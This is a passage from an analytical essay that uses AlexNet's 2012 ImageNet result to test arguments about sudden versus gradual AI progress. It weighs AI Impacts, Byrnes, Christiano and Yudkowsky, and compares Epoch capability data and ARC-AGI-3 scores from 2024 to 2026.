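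In a comment quoted on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Gwern explains why such trends can continue and still surprise people. Each method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and the overall trend continues only if a new method takes over when the old one levels off. In Go, the search methods that preceded AlphaGo had stalled, and on their own still could not beat human champions in 2021. On ImageNet, the older methods may also have stalled by 2012. A forecaster extending the trend beyond 2011 would have had to assume that a better method was about to arrive, without knowing which.

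Gwern also points to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the earlier trend on a standard measure of how well they predict text, but nobody knew beforehand which score would make a model useful. Similarly, nobody could have used a forecast of the error rate in image recognition to predict when the field would abandon its methods.

### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

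AI Impacts, which measured AlexNet's jump, has also reviewed the reasons for expecting one near AGI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare on measures that people care about. The group had verified about five when it wrote the page. Its later survey found many more, but in technologies that people had picked because their progress looked sudden. The page finds no convincing reason to think AGI is different, though it calls the question open.

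One argument for sudden progress is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea. If nobody has found that idea yet, finding it could cause a jump. If deep learning already is that idea, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which usually brings steadier progress. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things, yet jumps are rare. Convolutional networks, for example, were a simple and powerful idea but caused no jump when they appeared. They set a record on everyday photographs only after more than two decades, with the help of a million labelled photographs and a new kind of chip.

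Another argument is that a small improvement can cross an important threshold, as when a boat slightly better than the last one is the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend almost a hundred times as much to build one, so bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, since they were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

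AlexNet did not fit the reply about guns, because its gain was cheap. That reply assumes that manufacturers know a better gun is possible and roughly how to build it. Most vision researchers did not believe a better recogniser was possible, so competition to build one had not driven up the cost.

AI Impacts thinks AI is unlikely to overtake people at a single moment, because people differ in skill and the gap between people and machines varies from task to task. AlexNet's advantage over older programs was similarly uneven. When the task was to locate objects as well as name them, AlexNet won easily on terriers and lost badly on volleyballs. The average combined many separate comparisons, and in some of them AlexNet had not yet overtaken the older programs.

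The history of vision cannot test the argument that an AI could improve itself, which may be the most important one, because AlexNet did not help design its successors. AI Impacts says that such feedback would not strictly be a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, and that most feedback loops never come to dominate. Christiano likewise expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small change can have a large effect. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average, but grows without limit if it sets off 1.001. He also regards the networks of 2021 as doing "mass memorization of overlapping shallow patterns", so he could reasonably say that a contest in labelling photographs was not a fair test of his view.

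AI Impacts says it would expect jumps near AGI more strongly if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Its page discusses AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as a possible example but does not discuss AlexNet. ImageNet's error rate qualifies as such a measure if two earlier contests are enough prior effort. By AI Impacts' own estimate, the jump was too small, and it reaches ten years of progress only with less standard choices of trend. Even if the jump were clearly large enough, AI Impacts says that one jump among many areas of steady progress would not change its expectations very much.

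### A new method overtaking the current one

The view closest to AlexNet's history is that a neglected method will suddenly overtake the popular one. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts this for AGI. He argues that the human brain proves that a far better learning method exists, and that this method must be fairly simple because its design fits into our genes. He thinks language models do not use it and will never reach AGI. He expects that once researchers get the brain's method to do anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further work will turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically everything. This would take at most two years, and training might need only one gaming graphics card.

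Byrnes admits that it is "rather rare" for a very profitable technology to have a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. His evidence from neural networks is that LSTMs and Transformers, two designs for predicting text, gain accuracy at different rates as computation increases. He concludes that we can infer little about the next method from the curves for today's AI. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support his premise that the rates differ, but the difference they found directly was a factor of 8 to 29, much less than Byrnes needs for his argument.

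AlexNet fits part of this story well, because a small team with cheap hardware won with a method that most of the field had dismissed. But the method already had a long record of recognising digits, and AlexNet removed well under half of the mistakes. Much work remained afterwards. The next two ImageNet contests attracted 24 and 36 teams, and nearly all used convolutional networks. If each team spent just half a person-year on its entry, together they spent 30 person-years, Byrnes's maximum, on cutting one error rate from 16.4% to 6.7%. Byrnes would presumably reply that a brain-like program could work out new skills for itself, which no image recogniser can.

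The main objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* is that a weaker form of the new method will come first, and that people will combine it with what they already have. Neural networks entered speech recognition and object detection this way, as one component among older ones. They joined the existing trend in both fields before they took over the whole system. AlexNet, however, went from pixels to labels without any older parts.

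Byrnes doubts that the useful parts of a brain-like method would help a language model. Another commenter argues that evolution works in small steps, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. A third replies that people who copy the brain may add the parts in a different order. A steam engine copied piece by piece, for example, might not run until the last piece was in place. ImageNet's labelled photographs were arguably such a last piece for convolutional networks.

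Byrnes also compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and his new method to AlphaGo and its successors. The main objector points out that this comparison favours a slower change, because the earlier Go programs were already fairly strong. By analogy, language models would do a large share of human work before anything overtook them. The objector also estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to well beyond the best player. When computers are plentiful, that increase takes little time, but it is not instant.

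### Jumps, faster progress and changes of method

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "sudden" for three different events: performance jumps far above its trend in one step, the trend becomes steeper, or people change the method they use, whatever happens to performance.

In the ImageNet challenge, a jump in performance, a change in researchers' methods and faster progress all happened within about two years, which makes them easy to confuse. They did not always occur together on other tests. On the Switchboard telephone calls, the first deep network was barely ahead of the best alternative, but researchers changed their methods and progress then became much faster. On the MNIST digits, a network took a clear lead in 2003, but most vision researchers kept using their existing methods.

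Evidence that jumps are rare is therefore not evidence that change will be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a future in which early AI speeds up AI research a little, later AI speeds it up more, and AI eventually does most of the research. Progress never jumps, but the later stages pass very quickly. Christiano likewise forecasts that the world economy will grow faster and faster. Knowing whether AlexNet came three years early or ten is little help in judging that forecast, but the rapid fall in ImageNet errors after 2012 is at least the right kind of evidence.

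### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Recent data on AI in general show a steeper trend. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has held but has not clearly increased further.

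No single model on this index comes close to a ten-year jump. At the earlier rate, ten years of progress would be about 80 points. According to Epoch's figures, the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 41 points, from 125.8 to 167. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of language models trained to reason at length before they answer. If they caused it, a change of method within neural networks sped up progress without producing a large jump.

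Results on a single test can look far more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the leading models scored at most 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

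The rule that AI Impacts applied to AlexNet can be applied here too. The next table takes the scores of March and July as the earlier trend, treats the shortfall from 100% as the error, and calculates how early each of Astra's results came:

| Scale | Standard harness (62.7%) | Harness with OpenAI's features (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 3 months | 8 months |
| Logarithm of the error | 6 months | 6 years |
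| 1/error | 10 months | 780 years |

Estimates of how far this one model was ahead of its time thus range from three months to almost eight centuries. The largest is absurd because it compares a score close to the maximum with a trend that had lasted four months. It also compares Astra's result under one harness with earlier results under another, which gives the model credit for improvements in the software around it. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score, which narrows the estimates to between three and ten months. ImageNet also had two earlier records, but they were at least a year apart, and the organisers scored every team under the same rules.
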